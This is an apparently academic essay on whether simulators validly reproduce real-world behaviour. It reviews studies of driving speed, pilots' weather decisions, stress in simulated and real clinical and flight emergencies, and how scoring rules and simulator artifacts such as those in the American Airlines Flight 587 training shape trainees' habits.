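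Car speeds in the simulator did not differ significantly from those on the road, and at most cameras the gap was around 2 km/h. Truck drivers were significantly slower in the simulator at every camera except the last. At one of them, trucks averaged 67.4 km/h in the simulator and 76.2 km/h on the road. Trucks' lane position was similar in both settings, but car drivers kept closer to the middle of their lane in the simulator.

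The screens and the virtual tunnel were the same for both groups, so a general equipment fault can't easily explain why only the truck drivers changed speed. Real trucks exceeded the speed limit, and Lioi and colleagues think their drivers were making up time lost at customs checks and technical inspections. Drivers in the laboratory had not been delayed and had no customer waiting. They may also have kept to the limit because they were professionals who knew that a university was recording their speed. The simulator seems to have removed both a motive for taking risks and the danger that normally discourages it, and losing the motive apparently affected these drivers more.

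One weakness of this evidence is that the drivers in the simulator and on the camera footage were different people. Another is that 15 car drivers are too few to show that speeds were equivalent. Lioi and colleagues also claim relative validity for truck speeds because the simulated speeds were consistently lower along the tunnel. This standard is looser than the one above, since it doesn't test whether a change in the tunnel would affect real and simulated drivers equally. The researchers needed to know this because they planned to use the simulator to study the effect of a new ventilation system.

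The tunnel study and the one in The Hague each avoid the other's weakness. Knapper and colleagues followed the same people in both settings, but on the road two observers sat in the car with them, one in front and one behind. The drivers knew they were being watched both times, so the comparison is little help in measuring the effect of observation. Camera footage shows how people drive when they are not in a study, but the drivers filmed are not the ones tested in the simulator, and they may be making different kinds of trips.

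### Average drivers and individual drivers

A simulator can match drivers' average speed on the road without showing which drivers are fast. Suppose four people drive at 44, 48, 52 and 56 km/h on the road and, in the same order, at 52, 44, 56 and 48 km/h in a simulator. Both averages are 50 km/h, yet the correlation between the two sets of speeds is zero. If a warning then slows everyone by 8 km/h in both settings, the simulator has absolute and relative validity for the group, but its results still don't show who drives fast on the road. A correlation depends only on how far each person is above or below the average, so a simulator that added 10 km/h to everybody's speed would fail the absolute standard but rank the drivers perfectly.

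Groeger and Murphy found a case of poor ranking. Thirty licensed drivers in Ireland each drove two simulators, one built around a full-sized car and the other a desktop version with three screens. They dealt with seven kinds of situation, including bends, a pedestrian stepping into the road and a car reversing out of a driveway. They also drove on real roads for half an hour with an expert assessor, who recorded their faults under the rules of the national driving test.

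Drivers who did well in the desktop simulator tended to do well in the full-sized one, with a correlation of .63. But their overall simulator scores had almost no relation to the number of faults they committed on the road, with correlations of .05 for the desktop simulator and .11 for the full-sized one. Eleven drivers made at least one dangerous mistake on the road, enough to fail the real test, yet they had not done significantly worse than the other drivers in either simulator.

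With only 30 people, a true correlation of .4 would be compatible with these results, so the simulators may weakly predict road faults. The measures also differed. The simulators recorded measures such as reaction times and steering, while the assessor counted faults, and a driver who reacts quickly can still forget to check her mirrors. Costello, Barco and colleagues avoided this second problem in *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions* by scoring the errors of 61 drivers aged 66 to 92 with the same system in both settings, but they still found only modest correspondence.

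People may rank differently in a simulator than in real driving or flying, even if the average score stays the same, because some are used to video games, some feel sick in simulators, and some take the exercise more seriously than others. The spread of scores can also change. In *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Speed Research on Two-lane Rural Roads*, the middle speeds in the simulator and on the road were very close, but the fastest drivers were slightly faster in the simulator and the slowest slightly slower. The difference among the fastest drivers is the most relevant to research on dangerous driving.

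Groeger and Murphy conclude instead that driving consists of many largely separate skills. Scores for different situations were mostly unrelated even within one simulator, and different kinds of fault were mostly unrelated on the road. If this is right, an overall score from a handful of situations could not predict a driver's performance very well, however realistic the simulator.

### Risks that drivers choose

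Mullen and colleagues include risky traffic behaviour among the things simulators can validly measure. The evidence is best for speeding, which researchers can measure on the road without creating new danger. In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler tested a smartphone assistant that helps drivers catch green lights. They measured how far people travelled at more than 5 km/h over the limit. The assistant reduced speeding both in the simulator and on the road, but less on the road, so a simulator study alone would have overstated its benefit.

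When researchers place the calls, studies of phone use can show how people drive during a conversation they have agreed to have, but not whether they would have answered the phone. Knapper and colleagues, for example, had people talk on the phone while driving on a real ring road, to compare the effect on speed with the effect in a simulator. In real traffic, a sensible driver may let the phone ring, so a simulator that leaves drivers free to answer would have to reproduce their reasons for not answering.

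*A validation study of driving errors using a driving simulator* compared 47 Australian drivers on the road and in a simulator, and found no significant difference in how well they obeyed traffic lights and stop signs. The researchers counted this as early support for the simulator. But hardly anyone runs a red light during a driving assessment. If being assessed suppresses violations in both settings, the scores will agree whether or not the simulator can show who runs red lights when they aren't being assessed.

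Gap acceptance means deciding whether a space in the traffic is long enough to turn or overtake. Lioi and colleagues mention an earlier validation of their simulator for overtaking on rural highways, so comparison with real overtaking is possible. Researchers can film the gaps that real drivers accept, but they can't send an oncoming truck towards volunteers at shorter and shorter distances, as they can in a simulator. They would need data on those short gaps to tell whether people take more risk when a collision can't hurt them.

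Where road data are missing, some researchers compare behaviour in the simulator with what drivers report about themselves, and others use databases of road crashes. The self-report studies have found that people who admit to speeding, weaving through traffic or careless behaviour at stop signs tend to do more of it in the simulator too. This agreement is only weak evidence that people drive the same way on the road, because the same wish to look responsible could make someone understate her speeding on paper and drive slowly in front of researchers. Ouimet, Bédard and Bergeron, in *Using driving simulation to predict road speed choice by young male drivers*, note that critics fault questionnaires for this kind of bias. Crash records don't depend on anyone's honesty, but crashes are rare and have many causes, so a clean record is poor evidence of cautious driving.

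### Paying pilots to fly in bad weather

In *The Influence of Visibility, Cloud Ceiling, Financial Incentive, and Personality Factors*, Knecht, Harris and Shappell (2005) estimated that bad weather played a part in about 32% of deaths in American general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. Some of the pilots who died had trained to fly only when they could see where they were going. Working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, the researchers wanted to know why pilots take off in such weather and whether money affects their decision.

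Researchers asked 60 pilots to imagine working for a cargo company that had to deliver a drill bit to an oilfield in Texas. Each pilot saw one set of weather conditions in a high-fidelity simulator, with visibility of one, three or five miles and clouds at 1,000 or 2,000 feet. Everyone earned $17 an hour whether or not they flew. Half could also earn a real $200 bonus for taking off immediately, and the bonus fell by $50 for every half hour they waited. Pilots who stayed on the ground received new weather reports for up to two hours, but the weather never improved.

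Sixteen of the 30 pilots with the bonus took off (53%), compared with nine of the 30 without it (30%). The difference is only suggestive (p = .07), with a rough 95% confidence interval from about zero to almost 50 percentage points. The pilots' own accounts also suggest that the bonus had an effect. Twelve of the 18 who said it had affected their willingness to fly took off, compared with three of the 10 who said it had not. But the researchers asked after the decision, when pilots who had just flown into bad weather might have found the money a convenient explanation.

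Their interviews also give some idea of how the lack of real danger affected the pilots. Two pilots without the bonus took off in the worst weather. One did so at once, eager to try the expensive simulator and aware that he couldn't get hurt. The other hesitated for nearly an hour, then went up to have a look. Once he found the highway to his destination, he was too scared of losing sight of it to turn back, even though he was in a simulator. Both said they would not do it again, and when the researchers gave them the same scenario a month later, both stayed on the ground.

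Two pilots with the bonus also flew in the worst weather, and both mentioned that they couldn't be injured. But they had flown in similar conditions in real life and said they would make the same choice again.

Knecht and colleagues considered the objection that anyone might gamble when the payoff is real and the risk of death is zero. They asked pilots how embarrassed they would be to crash the simulator, and whether knowing it was a simulation had affected their willingness to take off. Neither answer reliably predicted who flew. The researchers concluded that this gave only modest support for the simulator's validity. Their caution seems right, because they added the questions partway through the study, so only 40 pilots answered the first and 51 the second, and pilots who took a silly risk may not want to admit why.

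Of the 30 pilots without a bonus, 21 refused to take off. They were in no danger, and the researchers had promised that everyone could fly the simulator afterwards. Most of them evidently kept to the fiction contract, or at least behaved as they thought a competent pilot should while government researchers were watching. Either motive could make them more cautious than they would be alone at a small airfield. So the experiment can't establish whether pilots in simulators are too bold or too careful.

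The effect of the money is easier to defend than the percentages, because both groups faced the same simulated weather. This argument for relative validity assumes that the bonus would also influence pilots in real flight, which nobody has checked. In the simulator, pilots weighed a real $200 against a simulated crash. In a real flight, the risk of crashing might outweigh the bonus so heavily that the money made no difference, or the bonus might still sway a pilot who was already undecided.

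The decision to continue into worsening weather is probably harder to simulate than the decision to take off. Knecht and colleagues describe a pilot ten hours into a flight who meets bad weather ten minutes from his destination. If he diverts, he certainly won't reach the destination he has spent hours flying toward, whereas he might continue without crashing. Studies disagree on whether the time already invested makes pilots more likely to continue. Someone who has spent half an hour in a simulator has much less to lose by turning back, and may want to see what happens if she continues.

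The experiment had no group of pilots facing the same choice in a real aircraft, and it is hard to see how it could have had one. Researchers can record a pilot's heart rate on a real flight, or have her practise a failure she expects with an instructor beside her, but they can't pay her to take off into a storm. Accident records can't replace that comparison because they include the pilots who flew into bad weather and crashed but leave out most of those who flew into the same weather and landed safely. To check the simulator's figure of 30%, researchers would also need to know how many pilots saw the weather and decided not to fly, which hardly anyone records.

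## Stress measured in simulated and real emergencies

Stress is easier to compare than risky decisions because researchers can record a pilot's heartbeat on an ordinary flight, or a doctor's during a real resuscitation, and then record it again in a simulator. In hospitals, at least, people mostly don't seem to be calmer in simulations, even though they know that nobody can be hurt. The cause of their stress in simulations is harder to establish.

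### Heart rate, heart-rate variability and cortisol

Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart when the body prepares for action, and parasympathetic nerves slow it down at rest. Heart rate depends on both and changes within seconds. Heart-rate variability, the fluctuation in the time between heartbeats, usually falls under stress.

A common measure of heart rate variability is the root mean square of successive differences. If four intervals between beats last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the successive differences are 50, 60 and 50, and the square root of their average square is about 54. If the intervals under stress are 600, 610, 605 and 615, the result is about 9. Other measures separate quick fluctuations from slow ones. The high-frequency part, with cycles of about 2.5 to 7 seconds, reflects parasympathetic activity. The low-frequency part is harder to interpret, but many researchers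 read a rising ratio of low to high as a sign of stress. These frequency measures typically need about five minutes of recording, so a brief fright may hardly affect them.

Heart rate variability is a popular measure of stress, but it isn't always dependable. *A systematic review of heart rate variability as a measure of stress* (2023) covered 17 studies of healthcare staff, and variability responded to stress as predicted in only 11. Brugnera and colleagues, in *HRV and Acute Laboratory Stressors*, note that speaking also seems to alter variability, because people breathe differently when they talk. This matters in simulations, where trainees often announce what they are doing.

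Cortisol, a stress hormone measurable in saliva, responds slowly to stress. It peaks 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event begins and returns to normal 40 to 60 minutes after the event ends, according to *Psychophysiological fidelity* (Peek, Moore and Arnold, 2023). A sample taken at the end of a ten-minute scenario can therefore miss most of the response. In *Cortisol and alpha-amylase as stress response indicators during pre-hospital emergency medicine training* (2015), ambulance teams went through five simulated emergencies in a row. Alpha-amylase, a saliva enzyme that reacts faster, rose every time, while cortisol hardly responded to the individual scenarios.

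Researchers usually compare changes from a resting baseline because raw values differ so much between people. In *Heart rate responses in critical care trainees during airway intubation* (Ji, Langley and colleagues, 2023), the 18 trainees' baseline heart rates at work ranged from 55.5 to 94 beats a minute, so a pulse of 95 would be a strong reaction in one trainee and almost none in another. In *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (2026), which used wearable sensors to study military medical teams in simulated aircraft transport, heart rate variability tracked the workload that people reported only after the researchers adjusted it for each person's baseline. But the method assumes that people are calm when researchers take the baseline. If a trainee is already nervous, subtracting her baseline hides part of her stress.

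### Two clinical studies that seem to disagree

For his doctoral thesis in São Paulo, *Nível de estresse durante o atendimento às emergências*, Dias (2015) followed 28 internal medicine residents through 16 real and 16 simulated emergencies. He measured their heart rate, blood pressure, alpha-amylase and a marker of inflammation at baseline and immediately after each emergency. All of these rose significantly after real emergencies, but only heart rate and the inflammation marker did after simulated ones. However, the size of the changes did not differ significantly when he compared the two settings directly, and he concluded that a simulation can be psychologically equivalent to a real emergency room.

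Baker, Bhalla and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion in *Simulation fails to replicate stress in trainees performing a technical procedure*. Eight trainee anaesthetists each performed a rapid sequence induction, in which the doctor quickly puts a patient to sleep and passes a breathing tube before stomach contents can enter the lungs, once on a real patient and once on a manikin. Half started with the manikin, and both times they had identical equipment and a senior anaesthetist present. In the operating theatre, their average ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency heart rate variability rose from 2.97 at baseline to 7.74 when they inserted the tube. In the simulator, the ratio started higher and barely changed.

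The two results that Ji and colleagues describe as conflicting are closer than they look. Baker and colleagues found no significant difference between theatre and simulator in the ratio averaged over the whole procedure (p = .20) or in the trainees' reported anxiety. The timing of the stress did differ (p = .045). It rose to a peak in theatre but was present from the start in the simulator. Dias measured people only before and after, so he could have missed a peak in the middle.

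The tasks also differed, since Dias's residents were treating emergencies and the theatre cases in the British study were uncomplicated. The British trainees did not know what scenario the simulation would involve, and Baker and colleagues suggest that they may have expected something to go wrong. That would raise their baseline in the simulation and leave less room for a further rise. So the simulation probably did cause stress, but too early, which would make it a poor test of trainees' manual skill under the greatest stress.

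Both studies were too small to settle much. A comparison of sixteen real and sixteen simulated emergencies could easily miss a moderate difference in stress, especially since most of Dias's residents took part in only one emergency, so he was mostly comparing different people. His stress markers also correlated poorly with one another, so the result may depend on which marker a researcher chooses.

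### Newer comparisons in hospitals

Ji and colleagues had their trainees wear Fitbit wristbands at work in Melbourne for three months, which yielded usable recordings of 191 real intubations. Each trainee also intubated a manikin once. The researchers expressed heart rate as a percentage of the range between each person's baseline and maximum. At the moment of intubation, the median rise was 16% with real patients and 26% with the manikin, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = .054). They concluded that the responses were comparable.

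A result this close to significance is not evidence that the two stress responses were equal, especially as 12 of the 17 trainees in the matched analysis reacted more strongly to the manikin and only four reacted less. The researchers had left out an eighteenth trainee, whose 59% rise was the largest in the simulation. But most of the real intubations were for planned surgery, while the simulated patient was deteriorating, so trainees may have reacted more to the manikin because its case was worse.

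Peek and colleagues compared more closely matched cases. They followed 12 staff on a British neonatal unit through 51 real emergency calls to births and 10 simulated ones, and no baby in either setting needed advanced life support. High-frequency heart rate variability fell by similar amounts in both settings. Twenty minutes later, it had recovered more after the simulations, perhaps because these ended with a discussion that helped people calm down.

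The staff also rated how demanding they expected each event to be and how able they were to manage it, on scales from 1 to 6. Subtracting demand from ability gives a negative score when someone rates the demands above her ability. The average score was 0.88 before real calls and −0.10 before simulated ones. Afterwards it was 3.33 for real calls and 1.00 for simulated ones. So the staff felt less able to handle an emergency with a plastic baby than with a real one. The statistical tests treated repeated calls by the same people as independent, which makes these differences look more certain than they are, but a separate study found something similar. *Too stressed to think?* (Betson, Fein and colleagues, 2024), a review of 22 studies, describes a comparison in which 33 physiotherapy students reported more stress with actors than with hospital patients, although heart rate and cortisol were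 comparable.

In *Comparing the stress response using heart rate variability*, Peabody, Ziesmann and Gillman (2023) recorded the heart rate variability of 19 residents during critical-care shifts and crisis simulations. No measure of variability differed significantly between real and simulated crises, and they took this to show that simulation can produce the same response. As with driving speeds, finding no difference in a small study does not show that the responses are equal. Still, the clinical studies together make it unlikely that simulated emergencies cause no stress.

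Few studies still compare stress in simulated and real emergencies, partly for practical reasons. A pilot study in *Advancing Rural Health Through Nursing Education, Community Partnerships, Research, and Workforce Development* (2026) used wearable sensors on nursing students in a simulation. The investigators judged the same sensors unacceptable for real practice because staff can't wear them during some procedures and the sensors may interfere with hygiene. A wristband causes less trouble than a chest monitor but is less accurate.

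### Acceleration and danger in the cockpit

A doctor giving chest compressions has a fast pulse whether or not she is afraid, and heart rate is an even less reliable measure of stress in pilots. In a hard turn, acceleration drives blood towards the pilot's legs, and the heart must work harder to supply the brain. Most simulators can't reproduce these forces, so a lower heart rate in the simulator may only reflect less physical strain.

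Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots*, had 12 experienced Spanish fighter pilots fly the same 45-minute combat mission in an F-5 jet and in its simulator, in random order. Their heart rates averaged 94 beats a minute in the jet and 71 in the simulator, and the simulator average was about the same as their rate before the real flight. Most measures of heart rate variability did not differ significantly between the two, and neither did the changes in anxiety. The pilots' ratings of physical exertion rose significantly only after the real flight. This looks more like the effect of acceleration and vibration than of fear.

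Ylonen and colleagues (1997), in *Heart-Rate Responses to Real and Simulated BA Hawk MK 51 Flight*, kept acceleration below twice the force of gravity for ten Finnish military pilots and found no significant difference in average heart rate between aircraft and simulator. As with the anaesthetists, the timing differed even though the averages were similar. Heart rate dropped soon after take-off in the simulator but not in the aircraft, where the final approach strained the pilots most.

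Acceleration probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Comparison of Cardiac Activity and Subjective Measures*, ten pilots flew standard airfield circuits in a light aircraft and in a virtual-reality simulator on a moving platform. Their heart rates were about 20 beats per minute higher in the real aircraft, even though circuits are gentle flying. Noise, vibration and knowing that the landing was real could all contribute.

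Veltman (2002), in *A comparative study of psychophysiological reactions during simulator and real flight*, studied candidates during pilot selection tests, so they had good reason to try hard in both settings. Heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate were similar in the simulator and the aircraft, but cortisol rose sharply only after the real flight. Veltman thought acceleration was the most likely cause. It may well have been, but the real flight also put the candidates in danger and the simulator didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effects of acceleration and danger.

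I think the best attempt to separate them came from dividing pilots by experience, which hardly counts as an attempt.

 

*Psychophysiological Assessment in Pilots Performing Challenging Simulated and Real Flight Maneuvers* (Johannes, Rothe and colleagues, 2017) reports on 15 pilots of AWACS radar aircraft (modified Boeing 707s). The researchers combined several measures into one index of arousal, scaled to each pilot's usual way of reacting. The hardest manoeuvre was mid-air refuelling, which brings two large aircraft within about 15 feet of each other. Five pilots who were new to refuelling this aircraft scored 7.1 in the simulator and 8.4 in the air. The ten experienced pilots scored 8.8 in the simulator and 8.5 in the air.

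Both groups flew the same manoeuvre in the same type of aircraft, so acceleration can't easily explain why only the novices reacted more strongly in the air. They may have worried more about a collision, or the real aircraft may have been harder for them to control. The evidence is weak, because there were only five novices and the test of whether the increase in the air differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = .095). Still, it suggests that a simulator can be as arousing as the real task for experts but less arousing for beginners.

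### Fear for the patient and fear of the examiner

A trainee's heart may race as much in a simulation as in a real emergency, but researchers can't tell from her heart rate whether she fears for the patient or for her reputation. *From incision to implantation* (2026), a study of residents performing cataract surgery, links a raised heart rate to mental load, the risk of error and pressure from supervisors.

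Being watched can have a large effect on stress by itself. Atlas of Science's *Does subjecting health students to stressful scenarios better prepare them* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 70 final-year nursing students to simulations with one, two or three other people in the room. Within the first minute, heart rate rose by about 4 beats a minute with one other person and by 14 with three. Concern for the patient can't account for the difference, because the simulations were clinically identical.

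Several studies in the review by Betson and colleagues suggest that simulations can cause stress for reasons other than fear for the patient. Twenty trainee orthopaedic surgeons showed more stress during a simulated operation when a supervisor was present. Among 148 medical students, stress seemed to come from simply being in a simulation, however complex the task. A trial with 26 students found no detectable difference in heart rate or stress hormones between those whose simulated patient died and those whose patient survived. If fear for the patient had caused their stress, the death should have made some difference, though a trial of that size could have missed a modest one.

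Fear of judgement is also consistent with the neonatal study's results. A senior member of the unit's medical team ran the simulations, whereas nobody observed staff for the study on real calls. Peek and colleagues told staff that the simulations were not an assessment, but suspect that staff felt assessed anyway.

### Equal arousal and unequal decisions

People might act differently in simulated and real emergencies even if they were equally afraid, because the link between arousal and performance is loose and can run in either direction. Betson and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students criticised by an expert were the most stressed and performed worst at a surgical task. In another of their studies, of 34 medical students, those with larger cortisol responses performed better. In a simulation, 11 paramedicine students and graduates did at least as well straight after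 exercise as after rest, although their bodies were working much harder.

*Association between cortisol levels and performance in clinical simulation* (2024) includes a trial in which 50 residents learned how to break bad news and 48 did not. After the training, the first group asked more open and directed questions in a simulated consultation, but their cortisol during it was higher than before, so judging the training by cortisol alone would have wrongly suggested that it made them worse. In *From stress to success*, a study of 30 emergency residents in simulated resuscitations, Queirolo, Mormando and colleagues (2026) write that whether physiological data can predict performance is still underexplored.

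To separate the sources of stress, researchers would have to vary the patient and the observer independently. Suppose that an assessor's presence adds 12 beats a minute to a trainee's heart rate, and that responsibility for a real patient also adds 12. Her heart rate would then rise as follows:

| | No assessor | Assessor present |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient | 0 | 12 |
| Real patient | 12 | 24 |

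Researchers who compared an assessed simulation with unassessed real care would find a rise of 12 in both and might conclude that the simulation was realistic. Peek and colleagues made roughly this comparison. Baker and colleagues had a senior anaesthetist present to fill in an assessment form in both settings, which corresponds to the right-hand column, and found a steeper rise with real patients. Eight trainees are too few to establish that assessment in both settings explains this result, but it is what one would expect if both kinds of fear matter.

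A better study would put the same staff in all four situations, with cases of similar difficulty. Researchers can't put patients in danger for a study, but they could randomise whether an assessor attends real calls. For the unassessed simulations, staff could agree beforehand to recordings that nobody involved in their training would see. *An adaptive simulation intervention decreases emergency physician physiologic stress* (2025) shows that a randomised trial can measure doctors' stress while they care for patients. The baseline should come from an ordinary quiet day, so that it doesn't include dread of the simulation, and the recording should run throughout to catch differences in timing. For pilots, the researchers could also record someone who sits through the same manoeuvres without flying, to estimate the effect of acceleration.

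To find out whether people behave the same way in simulated and real emergencies, researchers would have to record their decisions as well as their stress, including when they called for help, which treatment they chose and what they checked first. A trainee's heart rate might rise equally in both settings, but she might phone a consultant after two minutes in the simulator, because she knows that examiners reward it, and wait ten minutes on the ward, because she is reluctant to wake the consultant at three in the morning.

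## Habits and strategies learned from the simulator: accident findings, scoring studies and surprise tests

People who often train or sit tests in simulators learn a good deal about the simulator and how it is scored. They may exploit the scoring rule by doing what earns marks, such as phoning the consultant early because examiners reward it, even when it wouldn't help a real patient or aircraft. They may also learn a response that works only because of how the simulator was built, or prepare for an event simply because simulator sessions always contain it. In each case they are adapting to a simulator artifact, a feature of the simulator or its scoring that has no counterpart in the real task.

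These mechanisms need different remedies. A better scoring rule, for example, won't help if a pilot already knows that his engine is about to fail. None of the mechanisms requires cheating. A pilot can pick up a dangerous habit from a simulator while sincerely trying to fly well.

### Judging stall recovery by lost altitude

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Lowering the nose reduces the angle and restores the lift, but the aircraft usually loses height. Many airliners shake the control column as a stall approaches, and pilots practise responding to that warning in simulators.

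The American test standards for airline pilots used to ask for a recovery with "minimal loss of altitude". According to the FAA's safety alert *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language* (2010), the phrase was meant to allow for the aircraft's weight, its starting height and other conditions. But a survey of training programmes had found that some stressed holding altitude during the recovery, and some had set a limit in feet. They may have set these limits because an examiner can read an altimeter more easily than judge how well a pilot lowered the nose.

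A pilot has a reason to hold the nose up and rely on engine power to stay within such a limit. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Stall-Recovery Change* explains that jet pilots often learned to use power first for this purpose. One pilot told Flight Safety Australia (2021) that he had been shown how to recover a stalled Boeing 777 at 15,000 feet just by opening the throttles, because the aircraft had so much spare power. But at high altitude, an airliner may already be using nearly all its thrust when it stalls. Engines under the wings also tend to push the nose up when their thrust increases. A pilot who tries not to lose altitude in those conditions can keep the aircraft in the stall.

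In 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop and an Air France airliner both crashed after their pilots responded wrongly to stall warnings. The accidents led regulators to review stall training, but they are weak evidence that the scoring rule was to blame, because a startled pilot might pull the nose up even if no examiner had ever measured his altitude.

The FAA's *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012) told examiners to stop judging recoveries by altitude loss and to check instead that the pilot recognises the stall promptly, applies the recovery procedure correctly and stays within the aircraft's limits. The procedure now begins with reducing the angle of attack, and the guidance warned that some pilots might have to "unlearn" what they had done before. A later FAA revision still rules out a fixed figure for altitude loss. The new criteria make aerodynamic sense, but the FAA based them on recommended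 practices from manufacturers, airlines and others, not on a trial comparing pilots trained under the two rules.

### Checklists and experienced doctors

Medical schools often examine students at a series of stations where actors play patients. An examiner may tick off each question the student asks on a checklist, or give a global rating of how well the student handled the case overall. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared the two methods in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians each interviewed two of these actors for 15 minutes. The practising physicians got the best global ratings but scored significantly worse than the other two groups on the checklists.

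This is probably because experienced doctors skip questions. Suppose a checklist has 20 items and a physician needs only eight of them to make a diagnosis. She scores 40%, while a student reciting a memorised list scores 100% but may not know how to interpret the answers. The checklist would then measure thoroughness when the examiners want to measure expertise, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance.

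This doesn't show that the students were gaming the test, since the physicians could have lost marks just by working as they normally do. But students change their behaviour to suit how they think examiners are scoring them, and a student who expects a checklist has good reason to ask every question she can remember. In a clinic, those questions would take time from the next patient. Trainees on a surgical simulator could similarly be tempted to put speed and short instrument movements ahead of care if the simulator scored both but didn't register damaged tissue.

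Later studies found more support for checklists. When internal medicine residents in their first four years of training took examinations with 27 stations in total, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. The ratings rose without the checklist scores at only one station. A review of 45 studies found the evidence for checklists stronger than critics had thought. These results don't necessarily contradict Hodges and colleagues, because residents may still be learning which questions to ask, while practising physicians have had years to learn which ones they can leave out.

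Checklists could cause more trouble in uplift studies that score written plans. A student has to remember each question and take time to ask it, but a volunteer with an AI system can produce a plan that mentions every likely step with little effort. If markers give credit for mentioning a step, some of the measured uplift will come from covering more of the marking scheme.

### American Airlines Flight 587

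On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 crashed in New York shortly after take-off, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The aircraft had twice flown into the wake, or swirling air, left by the jet ahead of it, within about 15 seconds. The second time, the first officer turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. He then alternated between full left and full right pedal until the tail fin broke off, less than seven seconds after he first pressed a pedal.

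The rudder is the hinged rear part of the fin, and airline pilots mainly use it to line up with the runway in a crosswind or to keep straight after an engine failure. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the pilot had no need to use it here. The wake would have rolled the aircraft only about 10 degrees further to the left. His own rudder movements put about twice the certified limit load on the fin. If he had stopped at any point before the fin broke, the aircraft would have steadied itself.

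He had practised for a wake encounter in the simulator. American Airlines had developed a course on recovering from extreme attitudes after a review found that loss of control was the leading cause of large airliner accidents. In one exercise, the instructor told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulated aircraft then rolled about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other.

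The airline had programmed the simulator to disable the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the aircraft had banked to 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed, to make sure that it rolled that far. The controls then regained their effect over 1.3 seconds. Pilots did not know this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly. A pilot who pushed the rudder pedal all the way would see no effect at first, and then the aircraft would recover. The pilot could easily conclude that wakes are extremely powerful and that large rudder inputs are a safe way to deal with them.

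Investigators later had six pilots fly the exercise several times. On four of the runs they used set techniques, ranging from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank for each technique was between 104 and 107 degrees, so pilots in the exercise saw no disadvantage in using full rudder. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the sideways forces that would have warned them in a real aircraft.

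The real A300-600 responded very differently. At the speed of Flight 587, the pedals moved only about 30% as far before reaching their stops as they did in rudder checks on the ground, so the first officer may not have realised that he was applying all the available rudder. When the aircraft lurched to the right, he may have blamed the wake and pushed the opposite pedal. The exercise could have encouraged this mistake too, since it showed a small roll followed by a much larger one in the opposite direction.

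The NTSB concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wakes and led him to develop control strategies that would produce a very different response in flight than in the simulator. It named his rudder inputs as the cause of the accident, and the aircraft's sensitive rudder system and the airline's course as contributing factors. Two of the five board members wanted to list the course first among the contributing factors, because the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours of testing and operation.

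It is hard to say how much the simulator contributed. The classroom training also recommended using the rudder to control roll in some situations, although the instructor told pilots to apply it lightly and smoothly and warned against jamming the pedal. A captain who had flown with the first officer in 1997 recalled him pushing the pedals rapidly from side to side in a wake. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that the course had taught him to use the rudder that way. But the captain had never seen another pilot do it, and many of the airline's other pilots had taken the same course. The first officer seems to have been unusually worried about wakes, and the exercise probably reinforced a tendency he already had.

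The airline had received warnings about specific features of the training. In 1997, one of its own flight managers wrote that its simulators didn't behave like the aircraft in these conditions, and that training pilots in them was very likely to give them false confidence. Representatives of Airbus, Boeing and the FAA called the programme excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. People could have recognised before the crash that a simulator with disabled controls couldn't teach pilots what those controls do.

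### Pilots who know what is coming

Even if the simulator behaves perfectly and the examiner uses sensible criteria, a pilot may do better than he would in flight because he knows what is about to happen. Regular checks have to use fairly standardised scenarios, so pilots usually expect certain emergencies. They get a lot of practice carrying out the right response, but much less noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is.

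Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that their training routinely covered: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced these emergencies both in the form familiar from training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower, less appropriate and much more varied.

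Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that no check was reported on whether the pilots in this experiment were surprised. They ran their own experiment with 20 airline pilots, who first practised recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator. Each pilot then had the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, and half had the unexpected one first. The simulator caused the stall with a strong tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while quietly adjusting the aircraft's trim to raise the nose.

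The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would happen when they crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they said that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about illusions of movement. Just before this stall, they asked the pilot to rate how sick he felt on a scale displayed low beside the throttles, which took his eyes off the instruments. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one.

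The researchers scored the recoveries on four criteria based on the FAA's procedure. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each one.

| Criterion | Expected stall | Unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Began by lowering the nose, without large roll or rudder inputs | 16 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose enough, and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

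Fourteen of the pilots met fewer criteria when the stall was unexpected than when it was announced, and none met more. When the stall was announced, 80% of the pilots began the recovery correctly, but only 30% did so when it surprised them. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both cases and their reported anxiety did not differ significantly, so a researcher who measured only heart rate and anxiety would have missed the effect.

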